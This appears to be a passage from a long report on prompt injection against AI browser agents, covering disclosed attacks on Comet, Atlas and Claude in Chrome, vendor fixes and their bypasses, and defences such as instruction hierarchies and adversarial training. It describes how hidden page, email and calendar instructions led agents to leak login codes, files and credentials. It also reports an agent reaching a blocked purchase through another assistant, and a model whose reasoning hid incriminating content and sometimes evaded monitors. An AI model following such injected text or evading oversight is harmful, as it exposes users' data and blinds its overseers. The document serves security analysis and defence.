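The comparison is less reassuring in other ways. Willison points out that a person who misuses someone's browser faces social consequences, while an AI system cannot be held accountable. Everyone using the same model checkpoint also shares its weaknesses, unlike employees, who differ from one another, so an attacker can reuse an attack that works on one user against others. However, the company can update that checkpoint for everyone at once. The tolerable risk also depends on what the agent can do. An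 injection that puts a newsletter at the top of a summary is a nuisance, but users may not accept even a very small chance that the agent will send their tax documents to a stranger.

### Building the distinction into the model

Models may get better at telling whose instructions to follow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with email threads in which a colleague made two requests, one that the agent was allowed to carry out and one that it was not, which was to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, the newer GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models stopped sending them. The threads contained no deliberate deception, so the results show better judgement about permissions but not resistance to a determined attacker.

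Other researchers are changing the design of the model. A model normally represents a token by the same list of numbers whether the token appears in an instruction or in a document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) takes the numbers for document tokens in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The same word then has a different representation in each role. Program code applies the rotation, so nothing an attacker writes on a page can undo it.

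Zverev and colleagues trained several models this way on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. Attacks succeeded on average 4.9% of the time on one benchmark and 28.1% on another, compared with 14.7% and 45.6% for models that had only markers and a written explanation of them. Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for. But some attacks still succeeded, which shows that a model can have a label that no attacker can forge and still follow the wrong text. The tests also involved single exchanges, not an agent working through a series of pages.

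Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give labels more direct control. They act on attention, the step in which a model works out how much each earlier token should influence the one it is processing. Their formula for the attention score between tokens *i* and *j* is:

score = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d* + *B*(source of *i*, source of *j*)

The first part is the standard calculation, which compares two lists of numbers, *q* and *k*, each of length *d*, that the model derives from the tokens. The new term, *B*, depends only on the tokens' source, which an attacker cannot change even though they can change the words on a page. When the model is writing its answer and token *j* comes from an untrusted source, *B* is strongly negative, so the token has almost no influence.

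Three sets of attacks unlike those in training each succeeded at most 0.03% of the time against the three larger models tested. Zhang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which were revised repeatedly against this defence with full access to the model's internals. These succeeded about 1.5% of the time against a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with roughly 50% when that model had no defence.

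The results are strong, but the method does not yet suit a browser. It suppresses everything from an untrusted source, including legitimate text that the user wants the agent to read. In the examples they built for training and for one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues labelled only the attack as untrusted and the document around it as trusted. A browser could not label a page this way without already knowing which words were the attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot tell instructions from data within the same source, and suggest finer labels or a separate detector.

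Companies can also redesign the system around the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that depends on the model. It recommends treating the model as untrusted and having ordinary program code check each action against an explicit policy, which would have to adapt to the user's task. CaMeL is a design that puts such checks around a model, and Willison considers it credible. A rule in code can block a forbidden action however the attacker words the page, but it cannot ensure that the agent's permitted actions are based on true information. A page could still give a false price or delivery address, and the agent could enter it in a form the user had asked it to complete.

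## What happened when companies fixed reported prompt injections?

In three cases, researchers reported a prompt injection to AI browser makers and later published how the companies responded. Brave and the security company Zenity each reported an attack on Perplexity's Comet. LayerX, another security company, reported one attack to six companies.

Brave, Zenity and LayerX all have a commercial interest in the results. Brave was developing its own browser agent when it tested Comet, and Zenity and LayerX sell products for controlling AI agents and browsers. Most of the available information about the fixes still comes from these three, because the companies that made the fixes appear to have published very little.

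### Brave and Comet

Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, found the flaw while comparing Comet with the agent Brave was building. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, Comet passed part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request. Brave demonstrated the flaw with a Reddit thread in which one comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.

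The user only had to click Comet's summary button. The agent then looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. An attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account. The same-origin policy, a browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data, did not prevent this because the agent could open each site with the user's logins.

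Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix two days later, but Brave tested again on 28 July, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. Its final test before publication, on 13 August, indicated that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, and Brave published its account on 20 August. After further testing, Brave added a note that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here" and reported the problem again.

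Perplexity disagreed, saying it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity's Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*, a summary of news coverage. Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity's Comet that risked sensitive user data* dates the original report to 11 August, which would have given Perplexity nine days before publication, compared with 26 in Brave's timeline.

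The 28 July retest shows that Perplexity had not fixed the instance Brave reported. The later failure is harder to classify because "the kind of attack" could mean the Reddit demonstration itself or a variation on it. If it was the same demonstration, the fix may have passed the 13 August test by luck, or a later server-side update may have undone it. If it was a variation, Perplexity had blocked one instance but left others of the same class working.

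Neither company said what Perplexity changed. Perplexity may have reworded the standing instructions or adjusted a filter, since two days is rather short for retraining a model, but this is a guess.

Besides labelling page text as untrusted, Brave recommended that browser makers check the model's proposed actions against the user's request, ask the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and make the agent's powers unavailable during ordinary browsing. The last two could have interrupted the Reddit attack even after the model had followed the comment's instructions, because summarising a Reddit thread doesn't require access to Gmail. OpenAI put several of Brave's recommendations into Atlas, according to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page by Shivan Kaul Sahib, who wrote up the Comet research with Chaikin.

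### Zenity and Comet's access to files

The attack in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* began with a calendar invitation that looked like an ordinary job interview but had instructions for the agent far below the visible part of its description. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent followed those instructions to a website that contained more. These were in Hebrew, because the researchers had found that a language other than English made it easier to get past Comet's safeguards. The agent then searched the folders on the user's computer, opened a file of dummy passwords and sent the contents to a website the researchers controlled. In one run Comet warned the user only after it had sent the data, and in another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning.

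Zenity Labs reported this on 22 October 2025. A month later Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports for companies, raised the severity to P1, its highest grade. Perplexity told the researchers on 4 December that it was working on a fix, and released one on 23 January 2026, 93 days after the report.

Perplexity's fix stopped Comet's agent from opening addresses that start with "file://", which lead to files on the user's computer. Users could still open these addresses. The block is a hard boundary, meaning that program code enforces it whatever the model decides. Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions, which Zenity Labs considered useful but weaker. Zenity Labs praised Perplexity for treating the agent as untrusted.

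Zenity's preparation for the attack helps explain why a rule in code was the better choice. The researchers set up two Google accounts, one as attacker and one as victim, and revised the invitation until it worked reliably with many different user requests. A real attacker could rehearse the same way, then send the victim a single invitation. Zenity points out that so much rehearsal is conspicuous, so a company could notice it. But a safeguard that fails once in 50 attempts offers little protection against an attacker who can make the first 49 on their own account.

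On 27 January Zenity Labs confirmed that the original route no longer worked, but reported a way around the block. Browsers show a page's source code when the user types a certain command in front of its address. When the agent put this command in front of a file address, Comet did not block it, presumably because the address no longer began with the forbidden characters. Perplexity started on a fix the same day and released it on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that it worked. Zenity had meanwhile extended its publication deadline from 90 days to 120, and it announced the findings on 3 March.

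In this case the model behaved as badly as before, and the new mistake was in Perplexity's check. The check specified which addresses to block, so any way of writing a file address that the company's engineers had overlooked would get through. Anthropic's fix for ShadowPrompt instead accepted only one address.

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview of the company's browser research, describes a second bypass, in which a particular ending on the file address got it past the filter. Zenity gives no date for this bypass. Its detailed timeline mentions only the first one and stops at the successful test of 13 February, so the second probably came later. The overview also covers attacks that Zenity presented in August 2026, so the researchers could have found the second bypass as early as February or as late as July.

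It is also unclear whether Perplexity fixed it. Zenity says it reported the additional bypasses but doesn't give an outcome for the second, and Perplexity does not appear to have announced one. The detailed account still describes the attack as blocked, which was accurate for the version Zenity tested in February but may not be true of Comet's file block today.

*A calendar invite was all it took* (2026) questions both the speed and the quality of Perplexity's patching. The criticism of its speed is fair, since Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt in 20 days and Perplexity took 43 just to contact Zenity about this flaw. Once Perplexity and Zenity were in regular contact, the second fix took 15 days. Perplexity chose a sound type of fix but left gaps in it. Engineers can permanently close such gaps by making the code determine which file or page an address leads to before deciding whether the agent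 may open it.

Even a perfect block on file addresses would have stopped only some of the attacks that Zenity (2026) announced in March. Zenity also reported the theft of credentials from 1Password, a password manager that many people use through a browser extension. If the extension was unlocked, the same kind of invitation could lead the agent to take over the user's whole 1Password account. Zenity's timeline records fixes only for the file access.

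### BioShocking: one page, six products

LayerX named its attack after BioShock, a video game in which another character controls the player's character with a trigger phrase. The researcher, Roy Paz, built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once an agent learned that wrong answers won, the puzzle sent it to a page that redirected to the user's work account on GitHub, where programmers store code. The agent copied login credentials from the account and handed them over as the last step of the game.

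The attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three browsers from smaller companies (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma). None of the six agents treated the request for credentials as a violation of its safety rules. The credentials were a harmless text file in a test environment. In Techstrong TV's *Inside BioShocking*, an interviewer asked whether LayerX had documented such attacks in the real world. Eyal Arazi, LayerX's head of product marketing, described the research as high-level and theoretical.

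The companies' responses, as LayerX listed them when it published the research in June 2026, were very different:

- OpenAI received the report on 30 October 2025, and LayerX lists Atlas as fixed.
- Anthropic received it on 26 January 2026. LayerX lists its patch as failed.
- Perplexity received it on 20 October 2025. LayerX gives the status as "Closed / ignored".
- Fellou, Genspark and Sigma received it on 30 October 2025 and did not respond.

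Malwarebytes' *BioShocking* (2026) dates all six reports to October 2025, which would mean Anthropic had three more months to fix the problem than LayerX's own dates indicate. It also says that OpenAI's fix blocks LayerX's demonstration and that Anthropic's reportedly does not.

"Fixed" therefore applies only to one test page. LayerX does not say what OpenAI changed or when, or whether anyone tried a different game afterwards. If OpenAI trained a guard model to recognise pages that suspend the normal rules, an attacker might get past it with a less obvious story. If Atlas began asking the user before copying anything from a signed-in account, as LayerX recommends, the story would matter much less. Arazi told Techstrong TV that there were probably limitless ways to vary the attack.

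He also said that an attack of this kind may work for one person and not for another. The evidence that the Claude extension's patch failed is therefore stronger than the evidence that Atlas's patch worked. One working attack shows that the updated Claude extension was still vulnerable, but LayerX does not report how many times it tried Atlas.

The list also gives only LayerX's side. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, wrote on 24 June that Infosecurity Magazine had contacted the companies, but the article contains no replies. None of the six seems to have responded publicly to the findings since. Perplexity may have had a reason for closing the report, but LayerX's table combines "closed" with "ignored", which is a different response.

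Perplexity has disputed other research. When the security company SquareX said that a hidden interface in Comet let the browser's built-in extensions run commands on the user's computer, Perplexity called the report "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. That dispute was about program code, which outsiders can inspect. A dispute about how a model responded to a puzzle eight months earlier would be harder to settle, because the company may have replaced the model several times since then.

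LayerX credits only OpenAI's fix for Atlas, and OpenAI shut Atlas down less than seven weeks after Mascellino's article. Whether the fix carried over to the ChatGPT extension or the desktop app depends on where OpenAI made it. A change to the model or a guard model could protect all three products, while a change to Atlas's own code would have protected only Atlas. LayerX did not report testing the extension or the desktop app.

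Anthropic had a separate failed patch in the same period, also after a report from LayerX. The flaw let another browser extension, even one with no declared permissions, give instructions to Claude's extension. In a demonstration, the other extension had Claude share a confidential file from Google Drive and then delete the evidence. According to aicentral's *Open sesame*, Anthropic released version 1.0.70 on 6 May 2026 with new permission prompts for sensitive actions. LayerX got around them within three hours by forcing Claude's extension into "Act without asking" mode. Like Perplexity's file block, the prompts were ordinary code, but they couldn't protect users if an attacker could switch them off.

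### Comparing the fixes

The table covers the three main cases, with BioShocking divided by company. The days run from the researchers' report to the first attempted fix.

| Case | What the company changed | Days to first fix | Result of retest | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave: Comet | Unknown | 2 | Incomplete the next day; apparently successful on 13 August 2025; incomplete again after 20 August | Brave reported it again; outcome unknown |
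| Zenity: Comet's file access | Code (a block on file addresses), plus stricter confirmation by the agent | 93 | Original route closed, but a bypass worked; second fix successful on 13 February 2026 | Zenity describes another bypass, with no date and no word of a fix |
| LayerX: Atlas | Unknown | Unknown; at most 237 | Demonstration no longer worked | OpenAI shut the product down on 9 August 2026 |
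| LayerX: Claude in Chrome | Unknown | Unknown; at most 149 | Demonstration still worked | No later fix announced |
| LayerX: Comet | Nothing, according to LayerX | No fix | None | Perplexity closed the report |
| LayerX: Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | Nothing known | No known fix | None | No response to LayerX |

The upper limits for Atlas and Claude assume that each company made its fix before Mascellino's article of 24 June.

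Only Zenity's case includes a description of the fix, so the table can't show whether changes to models, filters or code last longest. It does show that a quick fix may not last. Perplexity's fix for Brave's report took two days and failed the next day. Its fix for Zenity's report took three months, but it stopped the original attack.

Brave's first retest and LayerX's test of the Claude extension found that the reported attack still worked after the company had made a change. Zenity's first bypass worked because Perplexity had stopped the reported attack but not every other attack that makes the agent open a local file. That class of attacks is limited, because a browser has only so many ways to open a file. LayerX's puzzle belongs to a much broader class that includes every story that could persuade a model to put its rules aside, and nobody can list all of those.

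Three cases are too few to show how often fixes succeed. Researchers also chose which cases to publish, and they are more likely to write about a patch they bypassed than one that held, so successful fixes are probably under-represented. All three cases involve Comet, so the results may reflect how Perplexity handled reports in 2025 and early 2026 more than how the industry handles them.

Public reports can also leave out which products failed. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working attacks, including data theft, but doesn't name the products because the companies declined to coordinate on disclosure. Outsiders therefore can't check whether those products have since improved.

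HashJack, an attack published by the security company Cato Networks, hides instructions in the last part of a web address, after the # sign, which the browser doesn't send to the website. Microsoft fixed Copilot in Edge on 27 October 2025 and Perplexity released a final fix for Comet on 18 November, according to Particle.news' *'HashJack' Exposes AI Browser Weakness as Microsoft and Perplexity Patch, Google Declines*. Google rated the problem as low severity and decided not to fix it in Gemini in Chrome because it considered the assistant's behavior intended. Claude's extension and Atlas resisted HashJack in Cato's tests but failed LayerX's tests, so resisting one prompt injection is weak evidence that a product will resist another.

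### New attacks on the same products

Some later findings do not show that a patch failed, because the companies had never claimed to fix those attacks. After the Comet report, Brave disclosed several more prompt injections in AI browsers, including instructions hidden in screenshots where a person could not see them. Sahib argues in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that these showed the first case was not isolated and that the whole industry was at risk. A fix that separated a page's text from the user's request would not necessarily cover words that reach the model inside an image.

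Zenity presented a larger set of attacks at Black Hat USA, a security conference, in August 2026. The attacks affected Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*.

The attack on Atlas started with a comment on the social network X. When the user asked the agent to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment led the agent to a page with further instructions. In one version, Atlas sent phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another, it filled a shopping basket on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had blocked the agent from pressing the final purchase button. The block worked, but the order could still go through because the agent asked Rufus, Amazon's AI assistant, to place it. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* credits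 OpenAI with taking security seriously and notes that the attack needed no software vulnerability.

In Claude's case, the user asked for a summary of recent emails, one of which contained instructions the user could not see. The agent then ran the attacker's code in pages where the user was signed in. That code could copy the inbox and share every file in Google Drive with the attacker. Zenity says this worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

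Zenity had reported the Claude attack to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and the Atlas attack to OpenAI in January. Both remained unpatched in August, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. OpenAI had acknowledged the Atlas report. Anthropic had classed the Claude reports as "informative", a label companies generally use for findings they don't plan to treat as flaws needing a fix. SecurityWeek says Atlas had no patch because the attack uses the agent's ability to read one site and act on another, which is what people want an agent for.

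Zenity concludes that as long as an agent follows untrusted instructions, an attacker will almost always find another way to the same goal. It has some evidence for this in the case of Comet and the user's files. Programmers often run tools on their own computers that they open through a browser, and Zenity got Comet to use such tools to give an attacker full control of the machine. The attacker can then read the files without the agent ever opening a file address. This works only on computers where these tools are running, so the file block still protects most people from the original attack, provided that Perplexity has closed the second bypass. Chrome and Edge did try to keep their agents away from pages served by the user's own computer, but Zenity reports that it quickly got past both restrictions.

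## How is the model updated separately from the browser?

OpenAI appears never to have explained its fix for LayerX's puzzle. In December 2025, however, it published a detailed account of how it searches for attacks on its own agent and retrains the model to resist them. One result was a new model checkpoint for Atlas, which every user received without installing anything.

### OpenAI's attack-and-retrain loop

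To search for attacks, OpenAI first trained a separate language model solely to write prompt injections that made the browser agent do something harmful, such as sending an email or moving money. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The attacker can test several drafts before committing to a final version. It sends each draft to a simulator, which works out what the target agent would do if it came across the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. If the record shows that the agent noticed the instruction but dismissed it as irrelevant to the user's request, the attacker can rewrite the instruction to look relevant and run the simulation again.

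OpenAI doesn't show outside attackers the model's full reasoning, so they learn less from a failed attempt than OpenAI does. OpenAI expects this advantage to help it find weaknesses first. That improves its odds, but an outsider needs only one attack that OpenAI's internal search missed.

Reinforcement learning suits this work because an attack on an agent may take many steps, and whether it worked is often clear only at the end. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the resignation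 instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, a method called adversarial training, and gives priority to attacks that still work. An agent that had learned from the resignation email would ignore it and write the out-of-office reply. By 22 December 2025, OpenAI had sent one of these versions to all Atlas users.

OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, standing instructions and other safeguards around the model. If it sees real attackers using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same process. OpenAI calls this a rapid response loop, but its account gives no figure for how long one round takes.

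### GPT-Red and the products that replaced Atlas

The December checkpoint was specific to the browser agent. By July 2026, when OpenAI announced the end of Atlas, the company had made this kind of training part of how it builds its general models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained alongside a varied group of defender models. GPT-Red is rewarded for successful attacks, while defenders are rewarded for resisting an attack and completing their original task, so a defender that refuses all work earns nothing. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red needs stronger and more varied attacks to succeed.

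Each practice scenario specifies what GPT-Red can control, which may be a banner on a web page, the body of an email, part of a file or the output of a tool. OpenAI used GPT-Red to write injections to train GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red did the same for each production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because criminals could use it too.

The method depends on attacks that work in simulation also working on real systems. OpenAI tested this on a vending machine in its office, run by an agent that another company, Andon Labs, built. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it also for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

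OpenAI has published less about the Chrome extension and the desktop app than about Atlas. Hawkins (2026), in *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, reported that the company had used what it learned from Atlas in changes arriving with GPT-5.6. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a separate model checkpoint for either product, so both probably rely on the general models' training.

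OpenAI continued that training with its next major model, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document from September. It also added a monitor that looks for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools in a product available to customers. This should cover the extension and the app when they run on Astra. The monitor is meant to catch misbehaviour that originates in the model itself, but it might also detect an agent that has started following instructions from a web page.

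### Ranking the user above the page

Adversarial training teaches a model through examples of attacks. OpenAI also teaches its models a general rule, the instruction hierarchy, about which instructions take priority. System messages, which come from OpenAI, rank highest, followed by developer messages from whoever builds a product on the model, then user messages, then tool messages. Tool messages contain whatever a tool returns, including the text of web pages, so the user's instructions take priority over any on a web page.

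Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact version of the rule. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses. Take the roles in order of rank, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that role *i*'s instructions allow. Then:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one, and otherwise ignores it.

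Suppose a system message forbids the agent to send any email the user has not asked for. The user wants a summary of unread mail, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents. No response can obey both the system message and that instruction, so the model ignores the instruction. Without the system message, the agent could write the summary and also forward the documents, and the rule as written would allow it. The garden centre's demand for first place would also get through, because the user did not ask for any particular order.

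The ranking only matters when instructions conflict. To use it against injections, the company has to supply a higher-ranking instruction that the injection would conflict with, such as one telling the model not to follow instructions on a page unless the user's task calls for it.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on short exercises. Each exercise has a simple high-ranking rule, such as never revealing a PIN or answering only in a certain data format, and a gap for a lower-ranking message. An attacker model writes a message to fill the gap, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it based on the result. The rules are easy to follow, so a wrong answer usually means that GPT-5-Mini obeyed the wrong message. A short program grades the answers, because a model can learn to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses.

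Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden. One asks for a password that the higher-ranking message describes as not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses. When the researchers left these exercises out, resistance to attacks rose slightly, but the average helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

Although the exercises were about things like passwords and data formats, the trained model also resisted every injection in a fixed set that resembled the attack OpenAI had demonstrated on Atlas. The model can still get the ranking wrong by giving too much weight internally to the lower-ranking request, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who wrote a text largely by how it sounds.

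### Changes that take less time than retraining

An attack can spread while a company is still training and testing a new checkpoint. When Atlas launched, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. A company can do this by changing the parts of the product around the model.

The vendor can update a guard model. OpenAI uses monitors alongside training because it can update them quickly when it discovers a new attack (*Understanding prompt injections*, 2025). Retraining a monitor doesn't change the agent, so there is less to test. The monitors can also catch people developing injections on OpenAI's platform before they use them on anyone.

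Guard models are weaker against attacks that look like ordinary messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a friendly email about a company restructuring, in which the sender claims that the reader's assistant is already authorised to look up employee details. OpenAI says classifiers placed between an agent and outside content usually miss attacks this well developed, and compares detecting them to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

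The company can also reword the standing instructions. A new sentence takes minutes to write and applies the next time the model runs. If OpenAI's attacker has found that the agent will resign on a user's behalf, the new sentence might require the agent to get the user's confirmation before sending any message about their job. The agent may still fail to follow it, and a broader rule could make the agent ask for confirmation so often that users stop reading the requests.

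Blocking a site is simpler. During its 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic blocked the agent from categories of sites including financial services and pirated content, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. If the block works, an attacker can't use the agent to move money on a banking site, even if the model follows malicious instructions in an email. But users can't get the agent's help with their banking either, and the agent may still follow an injection on any site not on the list.

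Users can also block sites themselves, as in ChatGPT's desktop app. *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI's documentation for the extension that connects its coding agent to Chrome, labels letting the agent use new sites without asking as an elevated risk.

Finally, the company can switch a feature off. The agent can only use the tools that the company offers the model, so the company can stop offering a tool or block the model's calls to it. Turning off file downloads, for example, would stop every attack that needs a download, but it would also stop the agent from downloading files for legitimate tasks. OpenAI went much further when it shut down Atlas.

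The table compares the five kinds of change. The speeds are estimates based on the work each one involves, since companies publish few dates.

| Change | Likely time needed | What it can stop | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model checkpoint | Weeks or months | Attacks like those in training, and some unfamiliar ones, wherever the company uses the checkpoint | Can alter any of the agent's behaviour |
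| Guard model | Days or weeks | Attacks that resemble ones it has learned to recognise | False alarms on harmless pages |
| Standing instructions | Hours or days | Actions covered by the new wording, if the model obeys it | More refusals or requests for confirmation |
| Blocked site | Minutes or hours | The agent's use of that site | No legitimate use of the site |
| Feature switched off | Minutes or hours | Every attack that needs the feature | Nobody can use the feature |

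The quickest changes are also the narrowest, except for switching off a feature, which can have a broad effect but takes the most away from users. A company facing a live attack might therefore block a site within the hour, adjust a guard model that week, include the attack in the next round of training, and then lift the block.

### How Anthropic, Google and Perplexity update their defences

In an account of its defences, Anthropic says it also combines training with guard models. During training, it shows Claude simulated web pages containing injections and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply, even if they sound urgent or official. The guard models are classifiers that check all untrusted content entering Claude's context.

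In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic tested attacks in invisible form fields, web addresses and tab titles, which an agent can read but a person would probably miss, and added defences against them. By the wider release in 2026, it had changed how it trained the model and its probes, and had added another set of classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. These probes are small classifiers that look for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. Because a probe reads one particular model's activity, Anthropic probably has to retrain or at least recheck its probes whenever it changes the model.

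A new checkpoint could change both what the agent tries to do and how often it pauses for approval. By default, the Claude side panel approves actions automatically. Anthropic says that in this mode Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs the user's approval. Users who choose "Manually approve" depend less on the model's judgement.

Google similarly combines confirmation prompts with training against known threats in auto browse. When Perplexity made Comet's agent stricter about confirmation, it could have done so by retraining the model, rewording its instructions or changing the tool code. Users would see much the same thing in each case, but only a rule in the code would make the agent ask every time.

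### What differs from shipping code

A server-side model update removes the last part of the patch gap, the delay before the user restarts the browser to apply a fix. Someone who has not closed their browser for a month gets the new checkpoint the next time they use the agent. OpenAI can also patch its cloud browser's engine without waiting for users, because that browser runs on OpenAI's servers, as The Indian Express's *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* reports.

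Users don't all get a new model at once. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as still rolling out. Companies often release software gradually so that they can stop if something goes wrong, and they can return users to an old checkpoint as easily as they can send them a new one. During a rollout, two people with the same version of an extension may be using different models. A researcher who retests an attack then could reach the old model and conclude that the fix had failed, or reach the new one while other users were still exposed.

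Browser version numbers don't help users tell whether the model has been updated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes for the browser's builds from October 2025 to March 2026 don't mention the December checkpoint. The 18 December build, the last before OpenAI announced the checkpoint, has one entry about the agent, a fix for conversation titles that failed to update.

The same model name may refer to more than one checkpoint. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A user who saw "GPT-5.6 Sol" in July and again in September may have used two different sets of parameters.

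Other server-side settings can be just as hard to see. OpenAI gave Atlas a "Watch Mode", which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user switched to another tab. When Willison tried it on GitHub and an online banking site in October 2025, the agent kept going after he had moved to another application. He had no way to find out whether OpenAI had not turned the feature on for his account, had not counted those sites as sensitive, or had made a mistake.

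Engineers can't read a new checkpoint the way they read an ordinary patch, so they have to run the old and new versions and compare how the two behave.

Updating the model on a company's server has one advantage for users. A new checkpoint reveals much less about the attacks it is meant to stop than a public fix in Chromium does. To identify those attacks, an attacker would have to try many injections and notice which ones had stopped working.

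### Evidence that updates make something worse

Guo and colleagues measured several side effects of training GPT-5-Mini on the instruction hierarchy. The model did as well as before on difficult science and mathematics questions. But in a comparison based on typical ChatGPT conversations, the share of its answers that beat those of an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%. Its score on a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The researchers call these losses slight, and a company might well accept them in return for a safer agent. But people who used the model only for conversation would get slightly worse answers and no obvious benefit.

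OpenAI reports no such loss from GPT-Red. It tested general abilities and checked for needless refusals, and concluded that the training had not affected normal capabilities. The two results are compatible because they concern different models and training methods, and GPT-Red's defenders had to complete their tasks to earn a reward. But OpenAI's conclusion applies only to the abilities it tested, and such tests could miss a side effect like SecAlign's drop in warnings.

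A new model can also be harder to supervise. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was more resistant to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but that its written reasoning was less useful for monitoring. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI doesn't attribute these changes to the training against injections. Less informative reasoning could still weaken the attack-and-retrain loop, because the internal attacker learns partly by reading the target's reasoning.

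Safeguards that suited the old model may not suit the new one. Guo and colleagues tried several on GPT-5-Mini before and after training. One repeated the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking message, and another had a second model rewrite the answer. Before training, the safeguards made the model more resistant and only slightly reduced its abilities. After training, they added little resistance and reduced its abilities more, and some left the model both less resistant and less capable.

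Some of these defences may still be worth keeping. A monitor that checked the trained model's answers did little against a fixed set of attacks, but it significantly slowed an attacker that learned from failed attempts. A company that tested the monitor only on the fixed set might have switched off a useful defence.

Changes made to an agent for other reasons may also affect its security. In February 2026 OpenAI reduced what it called the "laziness" of Atlas's agent, making it more persistent at tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails. This helped users, but it also meant that the agent would read more messages from strangers in a single task, and any of them could contain an injection.

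Companies can guard against relapses by repeating old tests, just as software developers keep the trigger for an old bug as a permanent test. OpenAI checks Astra against jailbreaks (prompts with which users try to get forbidden help from a model) from earlier rounds of testing. It has dropped two older sets of prompt injection tests from its system cards because recent models nearly always pass them. Those tests no longer show which model is better, but they could still reveal that a new checkpoint has become less resistant to these attacks, so there is a good case for running them internally.

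### Older, rented and on-device models

A new checkpoint protects only the people who use it. Atlas had a model menu in its sidebar from October 2025, and in November OpenAI added an option for the new tab page to remember the user's last choice. The December checkpoint went to the browser agent, so these menus may not have affected who received it. If a product's menu does control the agent's model, a user could keep using an older model for months without realising that the company had trained its successor against new attacks.

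The difference could be large. GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 was highly resistant. Even the three versions of GPT-5.6, which were released together, differed in OpenAI's tests of injections hidden in outside content, failing between 2.9% and 3.8% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Users can't take this into account if the menu describes models only by speed and intelligence.

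Companies eventually retire old models and move everyone to newer ones. This usually improves security, but people who had checked how the old model handled their work have to check the new one too.

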